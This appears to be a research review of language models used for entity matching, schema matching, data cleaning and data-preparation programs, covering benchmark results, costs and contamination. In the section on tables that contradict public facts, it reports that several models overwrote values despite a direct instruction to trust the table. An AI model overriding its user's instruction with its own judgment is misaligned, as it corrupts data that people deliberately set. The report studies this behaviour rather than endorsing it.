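When labels are available, the evidence best supports matching pairs with a trained model that reads both records and writes its answer. The comparison did not include today's leading models, which might do better without training.

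Most of the advantage of writing the answer over outputting a score came from two data sets. In one, about books, 82% of the matching test pairs had column combinations that never appeared in training. The model that wrote its answer scored 92 on this data set, and the one that output a score got 65. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94 without training on the task, so labels are less useful when new records look different from the training records.

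On the other data set, which covered films, the larger trained models did worse. For the version that outputs a score, F1 fell from 98 at the smallest size to 85 at the largest. Only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs in the training data shared a title, compared with 28.7% in the test data. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the larger models relied more on the shortcut of treating records with the same title as the same film.

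Larger models may also have lost marks for sensible answers if the data set contains many pairs like the researchers' own example. Two records for *From Time to Time*, both listing Julian Fellowes as director, count as different films because one gives the year as 2012 and the other as 2009. The researchers write that the durations differ too, but 95 minutes is the same as 1 hour 35 minutes. The record with the later year also includes a price, so it may describe a disc of the same film. When the researchers put more same-title non-matches in the training data, models of every size scored about 98, so they could learn the rule once they had seen it.

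### The cost of comparing every pair

Even an accurate matcher is impractical if it has to judge every pair. The number of pairs among *n* records is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which for 10,000 records is 49,995,000. Suppose each prompt has 200 tokens and each reply has five. At the November 2026 prices listed by Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026), in *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured about 16,900 seconds per million pairs for Qwen3 8B on one H100, a data centre chip. The totals would be roughly:

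| | Every pair | Five candidates per record |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to judge | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1,125 | $1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $90,000 | $90 |
| Qwen3 8B on one chip | 9.8 days | 14 minutes |

Having the model reason before each answer would cost much more. The right-hand column shows how much blocking saves by filtering out unlikely pairs first. Doubling the number of records quadruples the pairs but only doubles the candidates left after blocking.

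Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, tested three ways of finding the five best candidates. Word search favours records that share words, especially rare ones. It is fast and sensitive to model numbers, but it can't link "PS5, 1TB" to "PlayStation 5, 1000GB" because they share no words. Embedding search turns each record into a list of numbers and finds the records with the closest lists. It can link those two descriptions, but it also places the PlayStation 4 close to the PlayStation 5. The combined filter runs both searches and favours records that rank highly in either.

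If the filter drops a true match, the language model never sees it. The final recall is therefore

$$\text{recall}=\text{share of matches that pass the filter}\times\text{share of those that the model accepts}$$

With embedding search on the Abt-Buy product data, 94.4% of the true matches passed the filter. Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, accepted 96.8% of those, for a final recall of 91.4%. The results were much worse on two other product collections:

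| Data set | True matches that passed the filter | Best F1 with Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 91–95% | 0.87 |
| Amazon-Google | 79–83% | 0.53 |
| Amazon-Walmart | 86–89% | 0.49 |

On Amazon-Google, an F1 of 0.53 with a recall of about 0.79 implies a precision of about 0.40, so most of the reported matches were wrong. GPT-4 scored 74 and 90 on prepared pairs from the same two sources. GPT-4 also had worked examples, so the comparison is not exact, but a filter that keeps the five closest records fills the list with similar-looking records. Scores on prepared pairs can therefore overstate how well a complete system will work.

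GPT-5 did worse than Gemma, and its results are hard to explain. Its recall on Abt-Buy fell from 58% with word search to 28% with the combined filter, even though the combined filter let more true matches through. A fault in sending the requests or reading the replies seems a more likely cause than a lack of product knowledge.

### Sorting records into groups

Another way to reduce the cost is to ask several questions in each prompt. Zhang, Dong and colleagues put 15 error detection questions into one prompt for GPT-3.5. This cut the cost of a test from $8.14 to $2.99, mainly because the program no longer had to repeat the instructions for each question. F1 did not fall.

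For entity matching, a program can ask the model to group several records at once, then merge the groups from different prompts. If the model judges pairs instead, eight records make 28 pairs. The program can skip some of them, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. In an example from *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), judging pairs still took 13 calls.

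Comparing a new record with a group of records introduces its own errors. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models saw one to 16 records of a French company and decided whether a new record belonged to that company or to another with a similar name. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of the records from other companies when it saw one record, and 24.5% when it saw 16. The larger group also helped it find true matches, raising its recall from 11% to 71%. But in tests of six open models, larger groups made the models only slightly better at telling the companies apart, and mainly made them more likely to accept any record.

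One mistake also made the next more likely. When a group of four records included one from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted another record from that company 55% of the time, compared with 31% when the group had no such mistake. When Han and colleagues instead asked the open models to sort all the records into groups, the models made the opposite error, leaving a record out of the group where it belonged. This became more common as the set grew.

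The growth in false matches did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was usually enough to identify a company. Adding street addresses to the French records did not stop the growth. One reason may be that branches of a French company share a registration number even though their addresses differ, while subsidiaries have their own numbers, so here too the model has to apply a rule about what counts as the same company.

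To address this, Han and colleagues use labelled records to choose how confident the model must be before it adds a record to a group. For five of the six open models, recall was 1.3 to 2.1 times as high as when the model was shown only the first record, with no detectable loss of precision. Sonnet 5 and other models that do not provide token probabilities would need another measure of confidence, such as one based on repeated answers.

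### Matching columns

Schema matching involves fewer items than record matching, because even a large database has far fewer columns than rows. It is still difficult because many columns have similar names. A system called Matchmaker chose the right target for 62% of columns when mapping MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to OMOP, a common format for medical records. *ConStruM* (2026) reports 61% accuracy for a reconstruction of Matchmaker with GPT-4.1.

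Column annotation is a closely related task that labels a column with a standard concept instead of linking it to another column, as Cai and colleagues did for the ecological archive.

The strongest recent result for schema matching comes from Kirlik and colleagues at Tessera Labs, who tested the company's own system, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 matches one column at a time. By default, the system first assigns each source table to one target table and looks for matches only in that table and those linked to it. This restriction raised accuracy by 30 points in matching MIMIC-III to OMOP, where it excluded similar columns in other tables. It lowered accuracy by 52 points on a task in which one source table corresponded to several target tables, because the right answers were often outside the tables searched.

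Neither setting suited every column, even within one task. Kirlik and colleagues therefore ran the system both ways and had Claude Fable 5.2 choose between the answers when they differed, which happened for 26% of columns. Across 41 tasks with 3,162 columns, the average results were:

| Method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Search the assigned table | 75.7% |
| Search all tables | 83.1% |
| Use whichever setting is better for each task | 87.8% |
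| Run both and let Fable 5.2 settle disagreements | 91.5% |

The third row is a theoretical limit, because it uses the correct answers to pick the setting. The full method cost about one cent per column, nearly six times as much as the default but still only about $5 for 500 columns.

These percentages cover only columns with a known match. They don't measure how often the system would wrongly link a column that has no known match, such as "orders" in the customer example.

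## Are models cleaning the data or recalling it from training?

Most of the scores in the last section come from public tables that have been on the web for years. A model may have read these tables in training, or at least read a great deal about the hospitals, restaurants or products in them. It won't have seen a company's private customer file, so a high score on a public table may not carry over to that file. Contamination is the presence of test data, or its answers, in a model's training text. Ma and colleagues limited contamination in their prediction tests by using mostly data that was new or had never been public, but the usual cleaning benchmarks are much older.

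### Three routes to the same repair

Movies, one of these benchmarks, combines records from the film websites IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. In some rows, values from one site have replaced values from the other. In the row for *American Ultra*, the year would read "2014 2015 2016", and the correct repair is 2015. A model could reach that answer in three ways:

| Source of the answer | How the model gets 2015 | Would it work on a private table? |
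|---|---|---|
| A remembered row | It saw a clean copy of the benchmark in training | No |
| Knowledge of the film | It read elsewhere that the film came out in 2015 | Only for things that public text covers |
| The rest of the table | Other rows hold a single year, and the middle of three is a sensible choice | Yes |

In another error in the same row, "american_ultra", part of a Rotten Tomatoes web address, replaces the IMDb identifier tt3316948. Nothing in the table connects the two, so a model could correct the error only by remembering the row or knowing about the film.

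### Tests for remembered rows

The most direct test of recall is to show a model several consecutive rows of a file and ask for the next one word for word. If the rows hold names or measurements in no particular order, a model is very unlikely to get this right unless it has seen the file. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) ran this and similar tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two small data sets often used in teaching. For Adult, a set of census records, both models could continue the opening rows but not rows from the middle of the file.

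Memory also raised some scores. GPT-4 predicted which Titanic passengers survived with 96% accuracy on the original data. When the researchers disguised the names and changed digits that had no bearing on survival, accuracy fell to 82%, close to the 79% of a simple statistical model. Rewording the column names and rounding the numbers lowered it to 80%. On the Adult data set, accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%. Accuracy fell by about six points on average across five memorised data sets, but showed no consistent drop across five newer or less accessible ones.

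Asking a model to reproduce exact rows can miss weaker traces of a data set. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) instead used a multiple-choice test called KnowTable. Some questions hid part of a row and offered five ways to complete it. Others showed five complete rows, one of them real. On Adult, five open models failed to reproduce a single row in 250 attempts each, but all five beat chance on the multiple-choice questions. Most of the models also beat chance on Titanic, Iris and a set of credit card records. None did on four other public data sets, including one about mushrooms that dates from 1981.

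Silvestri and colleagues count any score reliably above chance as contamination. This definition is broad, because a model can infer that a person listed as a husband is male without having seen the file. When the researchers replaced column names and categories with codes, scores on Titanic fell sharply. But the codes remove the clues a model needs to apply general knowledge as well as those that might prompt a memory, so the drop doesn't show which the model had relied on. They note that a negative result can't prove a model never saw the data, and they did not measure how much contamination raises scores on other tasks.

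### Same errors, different names

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested data cleaning itself. Their paper came out in November 2026, ahead of its 2027 journal volume. It introduces CoRe, which compares four versions of a benchmark table:

- the original
- a fresh version, with other real records and the same kinds of error
- a word version, where made-up names built from English words replace the real ones
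- a syllable version, where the replacement names are meaningless.

The last two keep the original rows and leave every error in the same cell, so the researchers could compare repairs cell by cell. They replaced identifiers, phone numbers and postcodes with random values. The fresh records are new rows, but they may still describe things covered in a model's training data, since 33 of the 34 hospitals in the fresh hospital table also appear in the original.

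Yang and colleagues tested four commercial models and four small open ones, but not Claude or Gemini. The commercial models ran with reasoning switched off or set low. Each prompt contained no examples and 20 rows, each about a different hospital, film or brewery, so a model could not copy the right value from another row about the same entity. The table gives F1 for repairs in columns containing names or locations. A repair counts as correct only if the new value matches the reference table used as the answer key.

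| Benchmark and model | Original | Fresh | Word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| **Movies** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
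| GLM-5.3 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| **Beers** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Remembered rows seem to have contributed little. On Hospital and Movies, all four models did better on fresh records than on the originals, although the fresh tables may simply be easier. Yang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek and several open models to continue the benchmark files after ten rows. Many values in these files are predictable, so they counted only cells that simple rules could not guess. On Hospital, this cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 47% to 2%, and no model exceeded 8.5% on any table. In the beer file, many answers were other real beers from the right brewery, which suggests knowledge of breweries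 more than memory of the file. But Silvestri and colleagues found this kind of continuation test too coarse, and it left out three of the four commercial models.

The invented names had a much larger effect. In Hospital, nearly every error is a letter or digit replaced with an x. "Birmingxam" can only be Birmingham, but a damaged invented name may have several originals. Models were still fairly good at finding the damage. With syllable names, DeepSeek's F1 was 0.73 for detecting errors and 0.16 for repairing them. These scores imply that it edited about 130 cells and got only 28 right, so it replaced about 100 damaged values with different wrong ones.

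Part of the drop was unavoidable, because 97 of the 219 errors in the syllable version are in numbers, and no one could restore a random phone number from 20 unrelated rows. GPT-6.1-Sol handled this best. With word names it repaired 120 cells, and its F1 of 0.71 implies that nearly every edit it made was right. It seems to have fixed most of the errors outside the numbers and left the numbers unchanged.

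The syllable version also contains good evidence of reasoning from the table. Yang and colleagues built all the names from 24 syllables, so anyone who noticed the pattern could recover 95 of the damaged names. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, compared with 8 to 12 for the other commercial models.

A model can therefore score better on a public benchmark by recalling more names. Between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the original hospitals and from 0.07 to 0.31 with word names, but stayed at about 0.03 with syllable names.

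### Missing facts and unused clues

Some repairs to the Movies dataset became impossible when the films were fictitious. DeepSeek supplied the correct IMDb identifier for 78 of 190 real films but for none of the fictitious ones, whose identifiers were random.

The year ranges are a fairer test because they were the same in all the paired versions. Always choosing the middle year would have given the right answer for 167 of the 190 films (88%). DeepSeek got 173 right with the real titles, so that rule can't explain at least six of its correct answers. It got only 35 right with word names and 25 with syllable names, mostly because it chose the first year in the range. The other commercial models showed the same pattern. A model that repairs *American Ultra* correctly is therefore probably using information about the film from its training. The prompt did not say which year to choose, but the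 models could have left the cell alone or picked the middle year consistently.

In Beers, the damaged cell contains everything needed for the repair. For example, a model only has to split "San Francisco CA" into a city and a state. Seven of the eight models showed no significant loss with syllable names. Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, repairing 122 of 127 cities with the original names and 82 with syllable names.

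Extra evidence also helped with unfamiliar names. When the researchers gave DeepSeek 20 corrected rows and the positions of the errors, its score on the syllable version of Hospital rose from 0.16 to 0.75, though some of the corrected rows may have supplied the missing values directly. Baran, an older system that learns repairs from labelled examples, scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on all four versions of Hospital when given the whole table and the positions of the errors. TabClean, which has DeepSeek write a cleaning program, scored at least 0.96. Each hospital appears in several rows, which both systems could use to make repairs. On Movies, where each film appears once, Baran scored about 0.26 and TabClean almost zero.

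These results are encouraging for private tables with repeated records, provided the software gives the cleaning method access to those records. The scores for 20-row prompts probably understate how well a complete system could clean such a table.

### Errors in the answer key

A cleaning score also depends on whether the reference table is right. In Rayyan, a benchmark of medical articles, a spreadsheet program seems to have damaged the reference values. One date is 1/1/13 in the uncleaned table but 1/13/01 in the reference, and the same faulty conversion accounts for all 722 differences in the date column. A page range of 70-6 became "Jun-70".

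DeepSeek changed one journal's identifying number from "Mar-22" to 0003-3022, which matches the record in PubMed, a public index of medical research. It got no credit because the reference answer is "22-Mar", a faulty conversion of the number to a date. TabClean scored an F1 of 0.71 on Rayyan, but 434 of its 461 credited repairs reproduced this faulty date conversion. It had 150 labelled rows for developing its program, so it could have learned the mistake from them without having seen the benchmark in training.

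Yang and colleagues matched 44 of the disputed dates to PubMed records. The publication year agreed with the uncleaned value in 42 cases and with the reference in one. The data set's date column isn't precisely defined, so this check isn't conclusive for any single date, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the reference is wrong.

The Hospital dataset has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its reference lists Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, although the hospital's city, Sheffield, is in Colbert County. Three of the commercial models corrected some of these cells and lost marks for it. Outside knowledge can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, and a model that had memorised a faulty reference would score well by repeating its errors.

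### When outside knowledge helps

Using outside knowledge is legitimate in many real cleaning jobs. If an address list contains "Birmingxam", its owner wants it corrected to "Birmingham" and has no reason to care whether the model found the name in another row or learned it in training. A method that ignored common knowledge about cities would correct such errors less well.

*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with six other methods for filling in missing values on 20 public data sets. With 20% of the values missing at random, the typical error was about 0.19 of a column's range for both Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, against 0.24 for the best other method. But on nine artificial tables, MICE, a standard statistical method, beat the language models.

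The researchers had asked Gemini to suggest the public data sets, so these were probably in the models' training data. The artificial tables had no real subject, which removed both useful knowledge and any possible memory of the data, so the comparison can't show which of the two produced the advantage. Familiarity alone was not enough, since no language model beat the statistical methods on two well-known medical data sets, about hepatitis and breast cancer.

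The advantage can disappear on company data. In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) asked models to label columns in a public collection of sports tables and in real customer data from the software company SAP. On the SAP data, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.93 to 0.38. On columns that customers had added, GPT-4o scored close to zero and Claude scored 0.15.

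Both models are old, and unfamiliar content is only part of the explanation. The SAP tables also had cryptic column names, and 43% of their cells were empty, compared with 7 to 12% in public collections. *Mind the Data Gap* (Kayali, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison using models from the time of GPT-3.5, found a smaller gap, with an F1 of 0.89 on public tables and 0.71 on an events company's data. Organising the possible labels into a hierarchy raised the score on the company's data to 0.85, although the scoring then also accepted some near misses.

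### When the table should take priority

A table may differ from public facts for a good reason. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) lists several cases, including private or recently updated records and values invented for a simulation or a software test. A model that uses outside knowledge to "correct" these values damages the data, and the result looks more plausible than the original.

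Yang and colleagues tested this by giving well-known films the wrong directors. One row listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* (2008), which Pierre Morel directed. The test counted the assigned name as correct, so the model was supposed to leave it alone. These are the numbers of films for which a model put the real director back:

| Model | Ordinary cleaning prompt | Told to trust the table over outside knowledge |
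|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

Replacing Kubrick with Morel would be the right repair in most lists of films, so the first column doesn't show a fault. The second column does, because every model except GPT-6.1-Sol sometimes disobeyed a direct instruction. Models were much less likely to restore real locations. Even with the ordinary prompt, they changed at most 4% of the assigned hospital cities and 14% of the brewery cities.

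The same conflict can affect answers to questions. Wang and Liu's test, ContraTable, uses a football database in two versions. One has real facts, and the other has the same structure but swaps or alters details such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' birth dates. The researchers put rows from the tables in the prompt, always including the ones needed for the answer, and didn't tell the models which version they were reading. These are the percentages of correct answers to 214 matched questions, with the real version first:

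| Model | Look up one row | Follow links between tables | Compare or combine records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 |

The stronger models read a single altered value correctly but made more mistakes when they had to use it in several steps. Wang and Liu read the explanations behind the changed answers and found that many relied on real-world facts. But they didn't count how many wrong answers matched those facts, so other kinds of error may account for part of the drop. The models were all small or inexpensive, and the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Having the model write a database query would remove one source of the problem, because the database returns the stored value whether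 or not it is true.

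## Can a model write and run a whole data-preparation job?

A database query only reads a table, but a model can also write a program that changes one. For the customer table in the first section, a short Python program could put every date in one format, merge the two Shah rows and save the result. The model can instead edit the cells itself, as it does in most chats where someone pastes in a table and asks for a clean copy.

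### Editing cells or writing a program

A model that edits cells directly has to process every row, so the computation required grows with the table and recurs with each new batch. If the model writes a program instead, writing it takes about the same computation for a thousand rows as for a million, and running it takes very little. The program also gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input, whereas a model editing cells directly may treat two identical cells differently.

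The program is easier to audit too. A reviewer can read thirty lines of code in a few minutes, while checking direct edits means comparing the old and new tables cell by cell. A wrong rule in the program affects every row it applies to, but one correction fixes them all. Direct editing is still useful when each decision depends on what the text means, as with customer comments.

### From a sample of rows to a cleaning program

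TabClean, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues tested on disguised tables, has language models write a cleaning program and then runs the program without them. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TABCLEAN*, describe these steps:

1. **Sample.** Software picks some rows, between 110 and 369 in the tests, and a person supplies the correct values. This takes one to two hours.
2. **Diagnosis.** Software summarises the sample, including each column's formats, blanks and rare values. A model then lists the kinds of error and the evidence for repairing each one. It must skip repairs that the table can't support, such as guessing a street address.
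3. **Program.** One model plans the repairs and another writes them in Python. Every repair has a guard, a condition that a cell must meet before the program may change it.
4. **Validation.** TabClean runs the program on the sample and compares the result with the person's corrections. A model reviews the mistakes and the cycle repeats. The system keeps the version with the best score, which may not be the latest.
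5. **Reuse.** The chosen program runs on the full table and can run on later tables with the same columns.

For a table of 200,000 tax records, one of the repairs worked roughly like this:

```
for i, value in df["rate"].items():
    if re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+\.0+", value):
        df.at[i, "rate"] = value.split(".")[0]
```

The second line is the guard. It matches 7.0 and 10.00, which become 7 and 10, but leaves 7 and 1.95 alone.

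Another repair in the same program removed leading zeros from ZIP codes, turning 00627 into 627. This was scored as correct because the benchmark's clean table has no leading zeros. In a real address list, it would corrupt ZIP codes in New England and Puerto Rico, which begin with 0. Because the rule came from the labelled rows, a person could find the problem by reading the code but not by validating the program against those rows.

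The table compares the repair F1 scores of Baran, the older system that Yang and colleagues also tested, with those of IterClean, which has a language model find, check and repair cells directly.

| Data set | Rows | Baran | IterClean | TabClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Flight | 2,376 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Beers | 2,410 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Tax | 200,000 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
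| Rayyan | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Movies | 7,390 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

TabClean had two advantages in this comparison. It had at least 110 labelled rows per table, while Baran had 20 and IterClean had five. It also used GPT-5.2 for planning and GPT-5.3-Codex for the code, while IterClean ran on the small GPT-5 mini. The Rayyan score needs particular caution because Yang and colleagues traced 722 differences in that benchmark's date column to a faulty answer key. That would be about three quarters of the 960 errors that Wang and colleagues count.

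TabClean's precision was at least 0.99 on every data set, but the scoring counted a false positive only when the program changed a cell that was already correct. Replacing one wrong value with another counted as a missed error. The high precision therefore shows that TabClean rarely changed cells the benchmark defined as correct, but it doesn't show that nearly all its changes were right.

On the tax table, the model calls cost $93.49 for IterClean and $0.08 for TabClean. On the much smaller Rayyan table, IterClean was cheaper, at $0.85 against $1.66. These figures leave out the person's time. If direct editing costs *c* per row, generating the program costs *S* and labelling the sample costs *L*, the program becomes cheaper after

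$$N=\frac{L+S}{c}$$

rows, counting all batches together. With 90 minutes of labelling at $30 an hour, *L* is $45. At IterClean's cost per row, *N* is then about 96,000 for the tax table and 55,000 for Rayyan. A cheaper model would raise both numbers. For a small table that needs cleaning once, direct editing can therefore cost less, provided it works. On Rayyan, IterClean repaired almost nothing.

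Much of TabClean's accuracy came from repeated testing and revision. When a single prompt containing the same evidence replaced the whole process, average F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.77. When TabClean used its latest program instead of its best one, the average fell to 0.85, because later versions sometimes broke repairs that had worked. Accuracy also depended on the sample. With only ten random rows from the hospital table, F1 was 0.13, mostly because the program missed errors that the sample didn't contain.

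More expensive models did not reliably write better programs. When the same model filled every role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.93 at $1.39 per data set and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.91 at $1.71. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $11.63 and scored only 0.62 on the hospital data. The cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.17 on Rayyan.

Wang and colleagues tested the programs on the remaining rows of the same tables, not on data that arrived later. If next year's tax file had "7,0" instead of 7.0, the guard above would not match, and the program would leave the errors in place without a warning. The researchers acknowledge that long-term reuse needs a check for such changes.

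### Looking at the data before writing code

TabClean starts from rows that a person has corrected. Often, though, the user gives only an instruction, such as "standardise the currency column". A model given only the column name can't write the conversion, which depends on whether the cells contain "RMB", "yuan" or "¥".

*ProfiliTable* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a model inspect the data before writing the final program. In each of up to seven steps, the model writes a small piece of code, reads the result and decides what to look at next. For the currency task, it finds the right column and lists all its distinct values, so the final program can convert both "RMB" and "yuan" to the standard code CNY. A fixed sample of rows might miss a rare spelling, and listing every value in every column would fill the prompt with irrelevant text.

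On jobs with several steps, ProfiliTable with GPT-4o averaged 80 points out of 100, against 57 for the best of five other systems. But a script compared each attempt with the correct answer and sent ProfiliTable the score, and the system kept its best attempt. An analyst doing a real job wouldn't have the correct answer to score against. When ProfiliTable had only one attempt, so the score could not guide a revision, it averaged 68, which is still a clear lead and a fairer estimate of what the method adds.

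With GPT-5.2, ProfiliTable produced working code for every multi-step job, but only 49% of the results were fully correct. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system, also got 49% fully correct.

Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to follow faulty instructions literally, even when this harms the data. They call this the "Compliance Trap" but don't report how often it happens. In the customer table, for example, a model might be told to read all dates as month first. A program that did this would turn D. Shah's 07032024 into 3 July, although the matching record gives 7 March. A careful analyst would point out the conflict before changing anything.

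### The order of the steps

Even correct steps can produce a wrong table if they run in the wrong order. Suppose a supplier list contains one company twice, as "ACME" and "acme", and the job is to remove duplicates and put names in lower case:

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates, then lower-case | ACME, acme | acme, acme |
| Lower-case, then remove duplicates | acme, acme | acme |

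The first order leaves two rows because the names still differ when the program looks for duplicates. The order of steps can also make numbers wrong. A column might contain 15, −1, a blank and 10, where −1 means "unavailable". If the program fills the blank with the average first, it uses 8, because it counts −1 as a real value. The average is 12.5 if the program first turns −1 into a blank.

*CDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models follow such sequences. It uses text documents, such as web pages and scientific papers, instead of tables, and the models edit the text without running code. Some tasks only change the text, for instance by removing email addresses. Others also filter documents, for instance by dropping those below a certain length. A document might pass this filter before the model removes the email addresses but fail it afterwards.

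Each score below is the percentage of tasks for which the model produced an exactly correct result with at least one of three wordings of the instruction. The models ran with reasoning switched off where possible.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Several edits, order irrelevant | 23 | 22 | 26 |
| Several edits, order matters | 14 | 12 | 8 |
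| Same edits correct in both orders | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Filter before the edits | 62 | 58 | 33 |
| Filter between the edits | 25 | 33 | 19 |
| Filter after the edits | 15 | 24 | 14 |

The models scored low even on a single edit, so order is only part of the difficulty. They often changed spacing or other formatting, which counts as a failure even if the edit was otherwise right. The filter-first tasks are also easier by design, because a document that fails the filter needs no editing.

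Models' wrong answers give more direct evidence that they neglect the requested order. When the instruction reversed the usual order of two edits, 59% of the wrong answers from three models were closer to the result of the usual order than to the result of the requested order. Reasoning raised the scores of two Qwen3.6 models on filters by 18 and 20 points, but it helped less with the order of edits.

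If the model writes a program, part of this problem goes away, because a computer runs the steps exactly as written. The model still has to write the steps in the right order, and *CDR-Bench* does not test whether it can.

### When the request is unclear

Sometimes the right steps depend on a choice that the user never stated. Suppose a manager asks for a column of shipping fees, where shipping costs $5 for fragile items and $3 for orders of $100 or more. These rules give no fee for a sturdy $60 order and two fees for a fragile $120 order, but a program can still fill in the whole column.

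Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrepBench*, studied this problem with 306 jobs adapted from Preppin' Data, a series of weekly challenges for users of the data-preparation software Tableau Prep. Each job takes 3 to 18 steps, and nearly half need more than 100 lines of Python. The benchmark tests three abilities:

- asking the user about ambiguous parts of the request
- writing code that produces the right tables
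- turning the code into a workflow, a diagram of steps that people can read and a computer can run.

The researchers recorded the ambiguities in each request and also wrote a clear version of it. A simulated user, run by another language model, answered the model's questions about the ambiguities. The table gives the results in per cent. The F1 score for questions combines the share of questions that addressed a recorded ambiguity with the share of recorded ambiguities that the model asked about.

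| Model | Code, after asking questions | Workflow, after asking questions | Questions (F1) | Code, clear request | Workflow, from correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 55 | 35 | 51 | 85 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 22 | 51 | 75 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 25 | 51 | 70 | 45 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50 | 30 | 46 | 69 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45 | 16 | 46 | 65 | 28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 20 | 49 | 66 | 35 |
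| Qwen3-235B | 38 | 19 | 41 | 68 | 35 |
| DevStral 2 | 33 | 9 | 42 | 44 | 11 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 30 | 13 | 35 | 58 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 5 | 45 | 40 | 20 |

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's leading models would probably score higher.

With the original request and no chance to ask questions, GPT-5.1-Codex solved about 29% of the jobs. Asking questions raised this to 55%, and the clear request raised it to 85%. The 85% is probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.1 drafted the clear requests and the researchers automatically accepted a draft if GPT-5.1-Codex could solve the job from it. Still, clear requests raised every model's score by at least 27 points.

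Asking more questions did not guarantee a larger gain. DevStral 2 used more than 95% of its allowed questions and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. Nearly half of the ambiguities concerned special cases, like the sturdy $60 order. Models were worst at asking which columns should link two tables, apparently because they assumed their own interpretation was right.

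GPT-5.1-Codex scored 10 points higher on clear requests when it inspected the full tables with code, which supports the approach in ProfiliTable. But GPT-4o and DevStral 2 did worse after inspecting the data. Xu and colleagues suggest that models can lose focus and skip required steps when the extra information is long or poorly chosen.

Workflows are meant for people who can't read code. In one study, 16 people judged whether data-preparation procedures were correct, and they were right 85% of the time with workflows and 73% with code. The difference was six judgements out of 48, which could be chance. Models were poor at producing workflows. Even with correct code to translate, GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded only 68% of the time. Most of the failed workflows would not run, so users would notice those failures.

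### Larger jobs and the software around the model

The Preppin' Data challenges are teaching exercises. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses larger jobs. Its 344 tasks, 102 of them from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, have an average of 493 megabytes of data and a solution of 114 lines. By the same researchers' count, tasks in KramaBench, an earlier benchmark based on published studies, average 16 megabytes and 34 lines. The AgenticDataBench tasks also cover analysis, charts and predictive models, so the scores don't measure preparation alone.

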